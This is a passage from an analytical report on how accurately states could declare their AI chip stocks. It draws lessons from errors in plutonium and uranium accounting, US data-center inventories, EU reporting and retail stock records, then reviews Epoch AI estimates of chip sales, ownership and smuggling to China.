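| **Reported for the end of 2013** | **2,501** |

(The rows add up to 2,500 because of rounding.) The commission entered the 640 kg as an "increase by unloading" in 2013 and did not revise the totals for earlier years. Anyone comparing the two reports sees Japan's stock rise by 640 kg in a year when no such plutonium arrived. The new report's definition of unused plutonium covers fuel waiting to go into a reactor and fuel that came out unused, but not unused fuel still inside one, so the same thing could happen again.

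Measurement played no part in the omission at Genkai. The same report lists the material unaccounted for at Japan's three plants that handled plutonium in bulk as a shortfall of 1.7 kg at one and gains of 0.8 and 1.2 kg at the others, a total of 3.7 kg if the signs are ignored. The omission was more than 170 times as large, and it concerned sealed fuel assemblies that anyone could count. It is a closer precedent for a list of AI chips than the American shortfall, because chips can also be installed in a building that is switched off, and a baseline would need a rule for counting them.

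Japan's stock abroad had another problem of definition. Its power companies had sent used fuel to Britain for reprocessing, and Britain credited them with the plutonium in installments fixed by contract. The commission reported that Japan's plutonium in Britain had risen by 2.95 tonnes in 2013. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Japan's 2013 plutonium report* (2014), Japan had acquired 650 kg of German plutonium in Britain through a swap, and the remaining 2.3 tonnes was a new installment.

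The commission's staff told its acting chairman that the 2.3 tonnes had come from ongoing reprocessing. Takubo (2015), in *The Mystery of Japan's Growing Stockpiles of Separated Plutonium*, shows from British records that the plant had finished reprocessing the fuel from Japan's main type of reactor in September 2004. The staff later conceded that the 2.3 tonnes had not been separated in 2013, and that about one more tonne was still to come. By Takubo's reasoning, Japan's official total of 44.2 tonnes for the end of 2012 left out both the Genkai fuel and 3.3 tonnes of plutonium that already existed in Britain, which together would raise the total by 9 percent.

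Whether this is an error depends on what the total is supposed to measure. The commission's figure could be right for the plutonium Japan owned on paper, but it was too low for the plutonium that had been extracted from Japanese fuel. British officials have since complicated the count further by agreeing to "virtual reprocessing" of a small amount of awkward Japanese fuel, in which Britain credits the customer with plutonium that nobody has extracted.

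### How the IAEA checked South Africa

Britain and the United States audited themselves, but in South Africa outside inspectors checked a whole country's past production. South Africa had secretly enriched uranium and built six nuclear weapons, which it took apart before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. The baseline declaration it gave the IAEA that autumn included the uranium from the weapons but did not reveal that the weapons had existed. President F. W. de Klerk announced the program only in March 1993.

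Inspectors could weigh and measure South Africa's stock of highly enriched uranium, but to find out whether it was complete, they had to work out how much the country could have made. They went through the accounts and daily operating records of the enrichment plants, compared them with the declaration, and interviewed people who had worked there. South Africa cooperated and gave them access to places it had not declared.

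For the pilot plant, which made the weapons uranium, they also drew up a balance of uranium-235. An enrichment plant splits natural uranium into a small enriched stream and a large depleted one. The uranium-235 that goes in must equal the uranium-235 that comes out, so:

enriched product = feed × (feed level − depleted level) ÷ (product level − depleted level)

where each level is the percentage of uranium-235. The inspectors initially found an apparent gap in this balance. The formula makes it easy to see why one could arise innocently. Suppose that a plant takes in 218 tonnes of natural uranium, which is 0.711 percent uranium-235, makes 90 percent enriched uranium, and leaves depleted uranium at 0.30 percent. It should have made 1,000 kg. If the depleted uranium really averaged 0.32 percent, the plant made only 951 kg. An inspector who relied on the first figure would think that 49 kg was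 missing, containing 44 kg of uranium-235, or nearly two significant quantities. The whole discrepancy would come from an error of two hundredths of a percentage point in the depleted uranium.

In September 1993 the IAEA told its member states that, given the uncertainties normal in such data, it was reasonable to conclude that South Africa's uranium-235 balance was consistent. It had found no sign that the declaration was incomplete. The agency had judged the remaining gap small enough to have an innocent explanation. The UK Ministry of Defence listed South Africa with Britain and the United States as countries whose accounts showed discrepancies, but called such accounting "crucial" to the IAEA's verification in South Africa.

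The inspectors' confidence rested largely on detailed records, because many separate documents have to agree with each other. A forger hiding 50 kg of uranium would have to alter the records of feed, product and depleted uranium, and probably those of the plant's electricity use and daily operations. In 2008 North Korea reportedly gave the United States 18,000 pages of operating records from its plutonium program. The International Panel on Fissile Materials argues that it would be very difficult to falsify such a large set consistently, and recommends that states share their production records with the IAEA and each other.

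When two states have traded material, each can check its records against the other's. Britain recorded sending 5.37 tonnes of plutonium to the United States in exchange for tritium and uranium, and the American uranium account gives 5,366 kg for the same trade. The agreement supports the figure for those shipments, but the two governments had coordinated what they published, so it is weaker evidence than agreement between rivals would be.

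### Reading production from reactor graphite

Records can be lost or forged, but operating a reactor also leaves physical traces in it. In 1993 Steve Fetter, a physicist at the University of Maryland, proposed using such traces to check declarations of past production, an approach he called *nuclear archaeology*. The best-established technique, the *graphite isotope ratio method*, estimates how much plutonium a reactor has made in its lifetime.

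Many plutonium reactors, including the nine at Hanford, contain large stacks of graphite blocks that slow neutrons down. Operators replace the uranium fuel regularly, but the graphite normally stays in place. It contains traces of other elements, such as boron and titanium, whose isotope ratios gradually change as they absorb neutrons.

1. Inspectors take small samples of graphite from several places in the reactor.
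2. A laboratory measures the ratio between two isotopes of the same impurity. The amount of impurity in the original graphite does not matter, because the ratio was nearly the same in all natural material before the reactor started.
3. Analysts calculate how many neutrons must have passed through each sample to produce the new ratio. The total number per square centimeter is called the *fluence*.
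4. They use a computer model of the reactor to estimate the fluence everywhere else. Neutrons are most plentiful near the middle, so one sample cannot represent the whole core.
5. The same neutrons turned uranium-238 in the fuel into plutonium. Analysts use the model to convert the fluence to an amount of plutonium, which they compare with the declaration.

For step 3, they rely on the fact that an isotope disappears at a rate set by its *cross-section*, which measures how readily it absorbs neutrons:

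amount left = original amount × e^(−cross-section × fluence)

Boron-10 absorbs neutrons about 500 times more readily than titanium-48. Half of it is gone after a fluence of about 1.8 × 10²⁰ neutrons per square centimeter, which makes boron useful for reactors that have run only briefly. After long operation, almost none is left to measure. Titanium changes much more slowly. When titanium-48 absorbs a neutron, it becomes titanium-49, and the ratio of titanium-49 to titanium-48 rises from its natural value of 0.073 to about 0.16 after a fluence of 10²².

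For a rough version of step 5, suppose the core always holds 200 tonnes of uranium. At a fluence of 10²², the number of uranium-238 atoms that absorbed a slow neutron, including those in fuel since replaced, would equal about 2.7 percent of the number in the core at any one time. That would make about 5.4 tonnes of plutonium. A real calculation also has to allow for the additional plutonium made by faster neutrons, the plutonium that fissions before the operators remove the fuel, and the differences between the neutrons in the fuel and those in the graphite.

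Small laboratory errors lead to larger errors in the plutonium estimate. If the laboratory measured the titanium ratio 1 percent too high, the estimated fluence would be about 1.8 percent too high, because nearly half of the measured ratio was there before the reactor started. The plutonium estimate would then be about 100 kg too high, or twelve significant quantities. Taking more samples reduces the effect of random errors but not of bias in the computer model.

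Researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory next to Hanford, developed the method and tried it on a closed power station at Trawsfynydd in Wales. They cannot use it to check the 36 tonnes of plutonium made at Savannah River, because the reactors there used heavy water instead of graphite. Water that has been replaced holds no record of past production. The International Panel on Fissile Materials reported in 2010 that researchers were investigating equivalent methods for heavy-water reactors.

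The equipment in enrichment plants holds no comparable record, so the panel suggests examining the depleted uranium, which often sits for decades in cylinders beside the plant. The proportions of uranium-234 and uranium-235 in a cylinder can at least help show whether the plant was making low-enriched reactor fuel or highly enriched uranium at the time. Other measurements can date the material or show whether the plant was enriching uranium that had already been through a reactor.

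More recently, researchers at RWTH Aachen University in Germany have studied whether waste from reprocessing plants can reveal how long fuel stayed in a reactor and how long ago it came out. A history reconstructed this way could confirm or contradict the operating records, whereas graphite measurements can check only the lifetime total.

### What physical evidence cannot settle

The graphite method estimates only how much plutonium a reactor produced. If measurements of Hanford's graphite confirmed that the reactors had made 67.4 tonnes, inspectors still would not know whether the site's missing 1.27 tonnes was in the waste tanks or had been stolen.

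The measurement might help test a different explanation, that Hanford's books overstated production, but it would have to be very precise. An uncertainty of 2 percent in Hanford's production is 1.35 tonnes, more than the whole gap. Even at 1 percent, the result could not distinguish a true shortfall of 1.27 tonnes from a shortfall half that size with much confidence. The panel estimates that, for the United States and Russia, a 1 percent uncertainty in the reconstructed stocks would be equivalent to hundreds of warheads.

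The method works better against large lies. A state that had made 20 tonnes of plutonium and declared 15 would have to explain why its graphite indicated a third more production than its records. Inspectors would first need to rule out an innocent explanation, because neutrons can make materials other than plutonium. Britain's Chapelcross reactors made tritium for weapons as well as plutonium and electricity, so inspectors would need records of what was in the reactor at the time to interpret a fluence measurement there. The method is also no use for a reactor the state has kept hidden.

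Checking what happened to plutonium after production requires measuring the waste, which governments have been burying. The United States once offered to let the IAEA verify the plutonium going into its New Mexico repository, but the agency did not take up the offer. By 2010 the repository held about 3 tonnes of plutonium in chambers that the panel thought might be impractical to reopen.

Because none of these techniques is accurate enough to find a few warheads' worth of material, the panel also relies on people. Hiding a stock would involve hundreds of officials, scientists, engineers and guards, any of whom could report it. The panel calls this *societal verification* and wants disarmament agreements to encourage such reports. It is less reliable where informants face prison or worse, and even less reliable for a stock that only a handful of people know about.

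Physical evidence is also disappearing as governments demolish old plants. By 2010 the United States had begun decommissioning its Savannah River reactors and planned to dismantle eight of the nine at Hanford, while Britain and France had started on their main production reactors. The panel asked governments to leave key parts in place until international teams could take samples and to keep depleted uranium until someone had analyzed it. As a first step, it asked each government to offer one reactor as a test site.

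## Errors in honest counts of separate objects

The US plutonium account is a poor guide to how accurately a state could list its AI chips. Much of its error arose because workers had to estimate material they could not count, such as holdup and waste. Chips are separate objects with their own serial numbers, so a badly calibrated scale would not affect a count of them.

Even so, honest organizations often miscount objects, as Japan did with the fuel at Genkai. The best evidence on how often this happens, and why, comes from larger, more routine inventories of computer rooms and shop stock.

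### The US government's list of its data centers

In February 2010 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) started a program to close surplus data centers. It asked 24 departments and agencies to list all their data centers. Earlier official totals were 432 for 1998 and more than 1,100 for 2009. The agencies had a mild motive to leave sites out, since OMB wanted to close about 40 percent of the centers, but the officials who explained the errors blamed confusion and poor reporting.

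The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, tracked the list for years. The figures up to 2014 in the table below come from GAO's *Data Center Consolidation* (2014). The next three come from its reports *Data Center Consolidation* (2016), *Data Center Optimization* (2017) and *Data Center Optimization* (2018), and the last comes from MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology. OMB published no total for 2012.

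| Date | Data centers on the list | Of which already closed |
|---|---|---|
| July 2010 | 2,094 | – |
| December 2011 | 3,133 | – |
| July 2013 (22 of the 24 agencies) | 6,836 | – |
| May 2014 | 9,658 | 969 |
| November 2015 | 10,584 | 3,125 |
| August 2016 | 9,995 | 4,388 |
| August 2017 | 12,062 | 5,805 |
| Fiscal year 2018 | 12,166 | 6,250 |

The list of data centers passed 10,000 in 2015 and ended at nearly six times its original length, but agencies had left closed sites on it. Without those sites, the count was 7,459 in November 2015 and 5,916 in fiscal year 2018, so the number of open data centers fell by about 1,500 while the official total rose by about 1,600.

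OMB also changed the meaning of "data center" twice. The 2010 rule covered rooms larger than 500 square feet (46 square meters) that met strict standards for staying online. In October 2011 the federal chief information officer dropped the minimum size, and the following March OMB published a definition that included closets. In August 2016 OMB extended the definition to any room with at least one server that provides a service, even if staff use the server only for testing. Rooms with only network equipment did not count.

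The chief information officer attributed the growth mainly to the wider definition and better reporting, but did not say how much each contributed. Their shares can be roughly estimated from the dates.

| Period | Change | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| July 2010 to December 2011 | +1,039 | Wider definition |
| December 2011 to July 2013 | +3,703 | Either the definition or sites missing from earlier lists |
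| July 2013 to November 2015 | +3,748 | Sites missing from earlier lists |
| November 2015 to August 2016 | −589 | Unclear |
| August 2016 to August 2017, tax-office closets | +1,589 | Agreement on what the definition covered |
| August 2016 to August 2017, other sites | +478 | Unclear |
| **Total** | **+9,968** | |

By this calculation, definitions explain about 26 percent of the rise and previously unlisted sites about 38 percent. Nearly all the rest could be due to either cause.

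The evidence for the first row is good. GAO's *Data Center Consolidation* (2012) breaks down the 2,897 sites that agencies listed in the second half of 2011 by size, and 1,283 of them were smaller than 500 square feet. The Department of Defense had reported 936 sites in a format that left out their size, and later told GAO that 645 were large. Adding these to the 648 large sites elsewhere makes about 1,300, so without the new definition the total would have fallen well below the 2,094 that OMB had counted a year earlier.

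The third row is less certain. OMB did not change the definition between 2013 and 2015, so agencies must have been adding sites that the existing rule already covered. But two agencies were missing from the 2013 total, and some of the added sites may have been new. Others were probably small rooms whose managers had not realized that the 2012 rule applied to them, which is partly a problem of definition.

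Treasury officials reclassified 1,589 of the Internal Revenue Service's telecommunications closets as data centers after discussing the rule with OMB. This raised the national total by 16 percent, although presumably no one found any servers that the IRS had not known about. Eight months earlier, a GAO director had told Congress that the total was "stabilizing" at around 10,584, according to Nextgov's *The Government Finally May Have Found All Its Data Centers* (2016).

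News reports sometimes made the omissions sound larger than they were. SiliconANGLE's *Federal data center consolidation plan goes awry with 2,000 ‘forgotten’ facilities* (2015) reported that GAO had learned of 2,000 data centers that nobody had told it about. MeriTalk, citing a GAO official's testimony, gave a total of 11,700. The total GAO later published for November 2015 was only about 900 higher than the one for May 2014.

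### What the auditors could not see

GAO judged the agencies' lists reliable enough to measure progress, but its staff did not visit the sites. They compared each list with what the same agencies had posted on a public website. This comparison can catch a copying mistake but not a room that an agency left out of both the list and the website.

The lists also had visible gaps. In July 2011 GAO found that only one of the 24 agencies had supplied everything OMB asked for, and a year later only three had. Eight agencies gave partial figures for their servers, the listed item most like a chip. Three agencies had filled in an outdated form. OMB had announced the new form at meetings but had not posted it online or written to the agencies about it.

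An audit found a much bigger gap at the Department of Energy, which also published the plutonium balance. In May 2012 the department's inspector general reported that it had left out more than 520 data centers at contractor-run sites. GAO reported only 57 data centers for the whole department in May 2014. If most of the 520 still existed and met the definition, the department was listing at most about one in nine.

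Contractors operate many of the department's laboratories, so the omission may reflect a view that the department was not responsible for reporting their computer rooms. In December 2014 Congress required agencies to list data centers that others own, operate or maintain on their behalf.

### The European Union's reporting rule

The US government was counting its own rooms, but a state listing its AI chips would also need information from private companies. The European Union has recently tried to collect such information about data centers. An EU energy-efficiency law requires operators to report every year on sites with more than 500 kW of installed computing equipment, according to EUDCA, the industry's European trade association. The reports cover energy, equipment and data traffic. The first reports, covering 2023, were due by 15 September 2024, and later ones are due each 15 May.

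About 770 EU data centres reported in the first round, roughly 36 percent of those the law covered, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Renewables represent 87% of energy consumption in EU data centres*. The 36 percent figure is uncertain because it depends on an estimate that just over 2,000 sites were eligible. If 3,000 were eligible, the share would be 26 percent. The 87 percent in the title describes only the sites that reported, and operators with good renewable energy figures may have been more willing to report.

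The European Commission published its analysis of the 2024 round in July 2025. Several reasons for the gaps have come from the industry and people who follow it:

- Many operators did not have enough data, or did not have accurate data, according to Techzine's *New EU rules stall due to lack of data center data*.
- The rules let an operator leave out energy and water figures for 2023 if it had no system for collecting them that year, as the Uptime Institute, a data-center advisory body, explains. A site could therefore comply with the law and still submit blanks.
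- In colocation data centers, which rent space to other companies, the tenants own the servers. DIGITALEUROPE (2024), a technology trade group, argued that operators depended on their tenants for this information. It asked the Commission to wait until 2026 before requiring it, and complained that the rules left open how tenants could share data without exposing confidential information.

These reasons explain blank entries better than they explain why nearly two-thirds of sites sent nothing. Some owners probably did not know about the rule, and others may have ignored it. A count of equipment could be more complete than the 36 percent response rate suggests, since a company with a few very large sites is more likely to have staff who deal with regulators. But the reporting threshold makes the count less complete, because an owner with five separate sites of 400 kW each has 2,000 kW of equipment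 and does not have to report any of it.

### Stock records in 37 stores

Retailers count objects constantly and lose money when they miscount. DeHoratius and Raman's *Inventory Record Inaccuracy* (2008) examined nearly 370,000 stock records from 37 stores of one retailer and found that 65 percent were wrong. Studies of other retailers have found error rates between 20 and 70 percent.

The figure sounds worse than it is, because a stock record normally covers several identical items. If a store has ten identical shirts and the computer shows nine, the whole record is wrong. Suppose each item independently has a 10 percent chance of being miscounted. The chance that all ten are right is 0.9 to the tenth power, or 35 percent, so 65 percent of ten-item records would contain a mistake. With 20 items per record, an error rate of 5 percent per item would produce about the same share of wrong records.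 But real mistakes also come in batches, for example when a clerk enters a whole case under the wrong product, and this makes more items wrong for a given share of wrong records.

Differences between product categories accounted for 26.4 percent of the variation in error, and differences between stores for only 2.7 percent. The researchers found fewer errors where auditing practices were better, and more in complex store environments and under some ways of distributing goods. These factors explained 69 percent of the variation between categories and 67.6 percent of the variation between stores. Because categories and stores together accounted for only 29 percent of the total, the factors explained about a fifth of all the variation. Most of the rest was between records in the same category and store, so a manager would have had little idea which of them to distrust.

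Some of these errors have causes other than bad counting. Theft and spoilage remove goods without changing the record, and a misplaced item can be in the building while its shelf is empty. A retailer's 65 percent figure therefore mixes clerical mistakes with real losses, as a plutonium shortfall can.

### Which errors serial numbers can fix

The cases contain four kinds of error, and serial numbers help with some much more than others.

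| Kind of error | Example | What serial numbers can do |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as an item | Tax-office closets | Nothing |
| Who must report | Energy's contractors, European tenants | Nothing, unless someone else has a full list |
| Date of the count | Agency lists from different months | Expose double counts, but not omissions |
| Clerical mistakes | Retail stock records | Expose most of them |

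Disagreements over what counts as an item would remain even if clerks made no mistakes. The tax office could have put a barcode on each closet and still not known whether to count it. Recording enough detail helps because someone else can then apply a different rule later. GAO could not separate large from small sites in the Defense Department's list because the department had not sent their sizes. With the sizes, GAO could have calculated the total under either definition.

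Serial numbers do not make owners report, either, but they let inspectors look for undeclared numbers when another organization, such as the manufacturer, has a list of every number it issued. The European estimate of eligible sites is a much weaker check, since it may indicate roughly how many reports are missing but not whose.

If sites count on different dates, they can count objects twice or miss them when the objects move between sites. Suppose a company sends 1,000 servers from one site to another in July. If the first site counts its servers on 30 June and the second on 31 August, both will include the same 1,000, but a search for repeated serial numbers in the combined list will find the duplicates. If the dates are reversed, neither site will list the servers, and checking serial numbers will not reveal the gap. Both errors can be prevented by having every site count on the same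 day and list shipments in transit separately.

In 2011, US agencies' lists had different dates. Most agencies sent theirs in June, while GAO's totals used October data for the Social Security Administration and November data for Defense. OMB's total that December was 3,133, or 8 percent more than GAO's 2,897. GAO said the totals differed because agencies kept finding sites but had to update their lists only once a year.

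Clerical mistakes are the easiest to catch this way, because a repeated or impossible number stands out. In the earlier example, the clerk at a warehouse with 10,000 objects missed 300 and entered 280 twice. With serial numbers, a computer can remove the 280 duplicates in seconds. The list then has 9,700 entries, and its gross error falls from 5.8 percent to 3 percent, but its net error rises from 0.2 percent to 3 percent. An official who looked only at the total would think the correction had made the list worse.

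In one field experiment, radio-frequency tags on cases of goods also made shops' stock records more accurate, especially for the kinds of product where researchers already knew what caused the errors. A mistyped serial number can still make an object appear to be missing and add a number to the records that belongs to no object. Scanning the number instead of typing it prevents most of these errors.

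Totals can also pick up errors once someone copies them into a report. GAO's 2014 report gives the number of data centers closed by May 2014 as 976 in the text, 969 in a table and 742 in a chart. The text also gives the sum of 976 and the 2,689 planned closures as 3,655 instead of 3,665.

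## What is known about where AI chips are

No public list shows who holds each AI chip, so inspectors could not use one to check a state's serial numbers. The best public substitute is a pair of databases from Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI trends. *AI Chip Sales* estimates how many chips the main designers have sold, and *AI Chip Owners* divides them among companies.

### Turning revenue into chips

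Nvidia accounts for more than 60 percent of the world's AI computing power, but it rarely discloses how many chips it has sold. Epoch AI estimates the number from the company's financial accounts.

1. The analysts take Nvidia's quarterly revenue from computing products, which came to $102.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. They deduct 1 to 5 percent for software and cloud services.
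2. They split the rest among chip models, mostly by using what Nvidia's executives tell investors about each quarter's sales.
3. They divide each model's revenue by its average price, which they estimate from press and analyst reports.
4. They convert the chip counts into H100-equivalents.

The estimated number of chips depends on the assumed price. The analysts put Nvidia's revenue from its Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) at about $126 billion, which implies about 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each or 5 million at $25,000.

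In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave sales figures for Hopper and its successor, Blackwell, that allow a check. They cover sales outside China through October 2025.

| | Model (millions of chips) | Huang (millions of chips) | Model's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4.30 | 4.0 | +0.30 |
| Blackwell | 2.54 | 3.0 | −0.46 |
| **Total** | **6.84** | **7.0** | **−0.16** |

The model's net error is 2 percent and its gross error is 11 percent. The errors cancel less well in computing power, because a Blackwell chip is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, and the model falls about 0.85 million H100-equivalents short, or 7 percent. The Hopper result is also a weaker test than it looks, because the analysts had raised their price assumptions partly to fit Huang's figure. The Blackwell estimate, which was off by 15 percent, is probably a better guide to the method's accuracy.

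Huang's own figure was 6 million Blackwells, which counted the two pieces of silicon inside each chip separately, so Epoch AI halved it. A clerk who copied Huang's figure into a list of whole chips would have doubled the Blackwell entry without miscounting anything.

The evidence on other designers is thinner. Google buys its own AI chip, the TPU, from Broadcom, so the analysts start from Broadcom's revenue and estimate what each TPU costs. For Huawei, they combine other analysts' estimates of how many chips were sold. For Amazon's Trainium2, they mainly use a figure Amazon has disclosed.

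### How wide the margins are

Epoch AI draws many random values for each uncertain input, such as a price, and reports the range that contains the middle 90 percent of the results. Most of these ranges run from about two-thirds of the central estimate to 1.5 times it. Epoch AI is most confident in its Nvidia estimates and least confident in those for Amazon.

Past revisions show how much the estimates can change. In March 2026, after Amazon's disclosure, Epoch AI cut its count of Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million. Two months earlier, it had raised its estimate of the computing power of Google's TPUs by 36 percent but its count of them by only 5 percent, because it had decided that more of the chips were newer, faster models.

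The database leaves out Nvidia chips sold before 2022 and other designers' chips from before 2023 or 2024. It also omits gaming chips, some smaller makers and Nvidia's unsold stock, which was worth $21 billion at the end of 2025. These gaps lower the total, but other simplifications raise it. The analysts do not subtract scrapped chips, and Nvidia books a sale when it delivers to a server builder, perhaps months before the chip is running in a data center.

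Any total also goes out of date quickly. The world's AI computing power has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, or roughly 10 percent a month, according to Epoch AI. In January 2026 Epoch AI's published total was just over 15 million H100-equivalents, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Its later figure for the end of 2025 is about 20 million. If growth continued at that rate, the world had nearly 50 million by the end of September 2026, and the 2025 figures cover less than half of them.

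### Who owns the chips

Nvidia does not publish what each customer buys, but it has repeatedly told investors that large cloud companies account for about half of its data center revenue. Bloomberg's analysts estimate that Microsoft accounts for 19 percent of Nvidia's total revenue. Because data centers brought in 88 percent of that total, Epoch AI calculates that Microsoft accounts for about 21 percent of data center revenue. It assigns Microsoft the same share of Nvidia's chips outside China, and adds 3 to 6 percent because the biggest buyers pay less per chip.

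The large companies' estimated shares must add up to the total that Nvidia has disclosed. This limits the error for the group but not for any one company. If the analysts put Amazon's share two percentage points too high and Google's two points too low, the total would still match.

The best-documented large owner is CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI chips. It reported 250,000 chips and 360 megawatts of power capacity at the end of 2024. A year later it reported 850 megawatts but gave no new chip count. Epoch AI divided the added power by the consumption of newer chips and estimated that the company was running 781,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 758,000 to 805,000. A check using the ratio of computing power to electricity at another data center gave 734,000. Epoch AI considered the two results consistent, although 734,000 is outside the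 interval. The interval is probably too narrow because it reflects only three kinds of uncertainty.

Including chips that CoreWeave had bought but not yet installed brings the estimate to 852,000 H100-equivalents, or 520,000 chips. The analysts describe the uninstalled stock as 79,000 "GPUs" (graphics processors, the usual name for Nvidia's chips). But adding it raises their total by only 23,000 chips, or 71,000 H100-equivalents, so the 79,000 appears to be a count of H100-equivalents mislabeled as GPUs.

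The same confusion affects the most useful summary of this data, Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which examines how inspectors could enforce an AI treaty. The two researchers, who work at the Existential Risk Observatory, a group concerned with threats to human survival, used Epoch's databases to see how much of the world's stock outsiders can trace. They write that 15.7 million of 20.2 million "chips" can be traced to an owning company.

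The figures must be in H100-equivalents, and they date from the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at around 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly 25 percent of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million. The five largest American owners together hold 71 percent. Adding the shares of CoreWeave and xAI, the AI developer now owned by SpaceX, gives exactly the traced figure.

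| Owner, end of 2025 | Millions of H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | 14.3 |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 |
| xAI | 0.55 |
| **Traced to a company** | **15.7** |
| Customers in China, excluding smuggled chips | 1.12 |
| Other owners | 3.36 |
| **Total** | **20.2** |

"Other owners" are mostly smaller cloud companies, along with government-backed projects, research laboratories and firms such as Tesla, which reported 120,000 H100-equivalents in 2025. Some of the owners are unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace much of the 4.5 million outside the traced group, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They give no calculation for that million, so it is best read as a guess.

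Knowing who owns the chips does not establish where they are. The same researchers report that Epoch has identified large data centers that house about 3 million H100-equivalents, or 15 percent of the 20.2 million. Epoch's staff found them through building permits, company documents and satellite images, and did not look for small sites. The catalogue does not list buildings for the other 85 percent.

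A national declaration would also require knowing which country the chips are in. Epoch AI did not track this in its ownership data, and American cloud companies often build data centers abroad. In October 2026 Epoch AI published separate estimates based on customs records. According to its *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself. The 72 percent figure measures location, and its closeness to the 71 percent owned by the five American companies is a coincidence.

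Ownership can be unclear. xAI and outside investors jointly own one of xAI's two large data centers in Memphis, but the databases credit all of it to xAI. OpenAI runs most of its work on chips that belong to Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. If a government asked every company how many chips it "has", the owner and the renter could easily both report the same chips.

### What makers and owners already record

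Most of this uncertainty exists because outsiders make the estimates. Epoch's analysts have to infer Microsoft's purchases from other people's estimates, whereas Microsoft can look them up. A government compiling a declaration can require the company to report its purchases and can check them against the manufacturer's sales records. A factor-of-two uncertainty in a public estimate is therefore very weak evidence of how wrong an honest declaration would be.

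*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes existing records, mostly to help the US government enforce its limits on chip exports. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers those limits.

| Who keeps records | What they contain | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chip makers | A serial number for each chip, and on advanced chips a unique cryptographic key | Later sales by other companies |
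| Exporters | Invoices, purchase orders, shipping papers and an electronic filing before each export | Chips that never leave the country |
| BIS | Quantities and buyers from license applications and export filings | What is at a site today |
| Owners | Delivery reports, inventory logs and databases of what is in each rack | Chips in the same building that belong to someone else |

Records of AI chips are good at each end of the supply chain and weaker in the middle. Nvidia sells some chips directly to the companies that use them. It sells others to server builders such as Dell and Super Micro, or to a few big distributors, which supply many small resellers around the world. Avellar and Grunewald consider it infeasible to follow the paperwork for every chip through this network. A government that wants to count the chips on its own territory may find it easier to start from the data centers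 and work back.

Totals from export filings also include chips that have since moved on or broken. US record-keeping rules do not require exporters or their customers to keep inventory logs, except for a class of data centers that BIS has approved in advance, which must keep logs and report twice a year. No central register links serial numbers to current owners, though several researchers have proposed a chip census or registry.

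An owner's ledger needs regular updates to stay accurate. At the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, staff replaced about 0.45 percent of 1,056 Nvidia chips each year because of faults. At that rate, a state with a million chips would replace 4,500 a year. If nobody updated the serial numbers, after a year the list would include 4,500 chips that were gone and omit their 4,500 replacements. The total would still be right, but the gross error, which counts both kinds of mistake, would be 0.9 percent.

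### Chips that a government does not know it hosts

Asking owners works less well when they obtained their chips illegally. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have moved many there. The following table shows three groups' estimates of how many. The ranges are 90 percent intervals.

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents |
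|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–2025 | 378,000 (191,000–1.0 million) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 2024–2025 | 466,000 (211,000–1.1 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

All the figures come from the comparison in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips were smuggled to China in 2024. ChinaTalk, which published *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, is a newsletter on Chinese technology.

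The estimates overlap, but they are not fully independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch borrowed part of the CNAS model, so a mistake in the CNAS work could affect all three. The underlying evidence is also thin. CNAS (2025) found 132 offers of restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. The report described this data as patchy and probably unreliable.

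Epoch AI also added up the publicly alleged smuggling cases, which come to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for nearly 90 percent of these chips, and most of the allegations have not been proven in court. To estimate total smuggling, Epoch AI assumed that investigators detect about a quarter of it. It based this partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, but there is no strong reason to think that chip smugglers are caught at the same rate. The estimate would be much too high if the true rate were 60 percent and much too low if it were 10 percent.

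Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China, according to Epoch AI. Epoch considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. In the largest criminal case, $2.5 billion allegedly bought about 80,000 chips. At that price, the $3.2 billion gap would be roughly 100,000 chips. Customs records can also differ for innocent reasons, for example if one country leaves out goods that only pass through its ports. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, examined six months of government records and concluded that its findings "almost certainly understate" the number of diverted chips.

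Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, according to press reports quoted by Epoch AI. Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips at the company's sites. In plutonium accounting terms, the inventory difference is about 50,000 chips, or 37 percent of the book inventory. The reports do not establish where the other chips were. Some may have been in storage or in transit, and Epoch's model allows that none of them may have reached China.

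A chip that leaves a country unrecorded can cause errors in two declarations. Suppose a government compiles its baseline from import records and counts 50,000 chips that have since gone to a neighbor, which does not know it has them. Its declaration is 50,000 too high and the neighbor's is 50,000 too low. The errors cancel in the world total, and neither government has deceived anyone.

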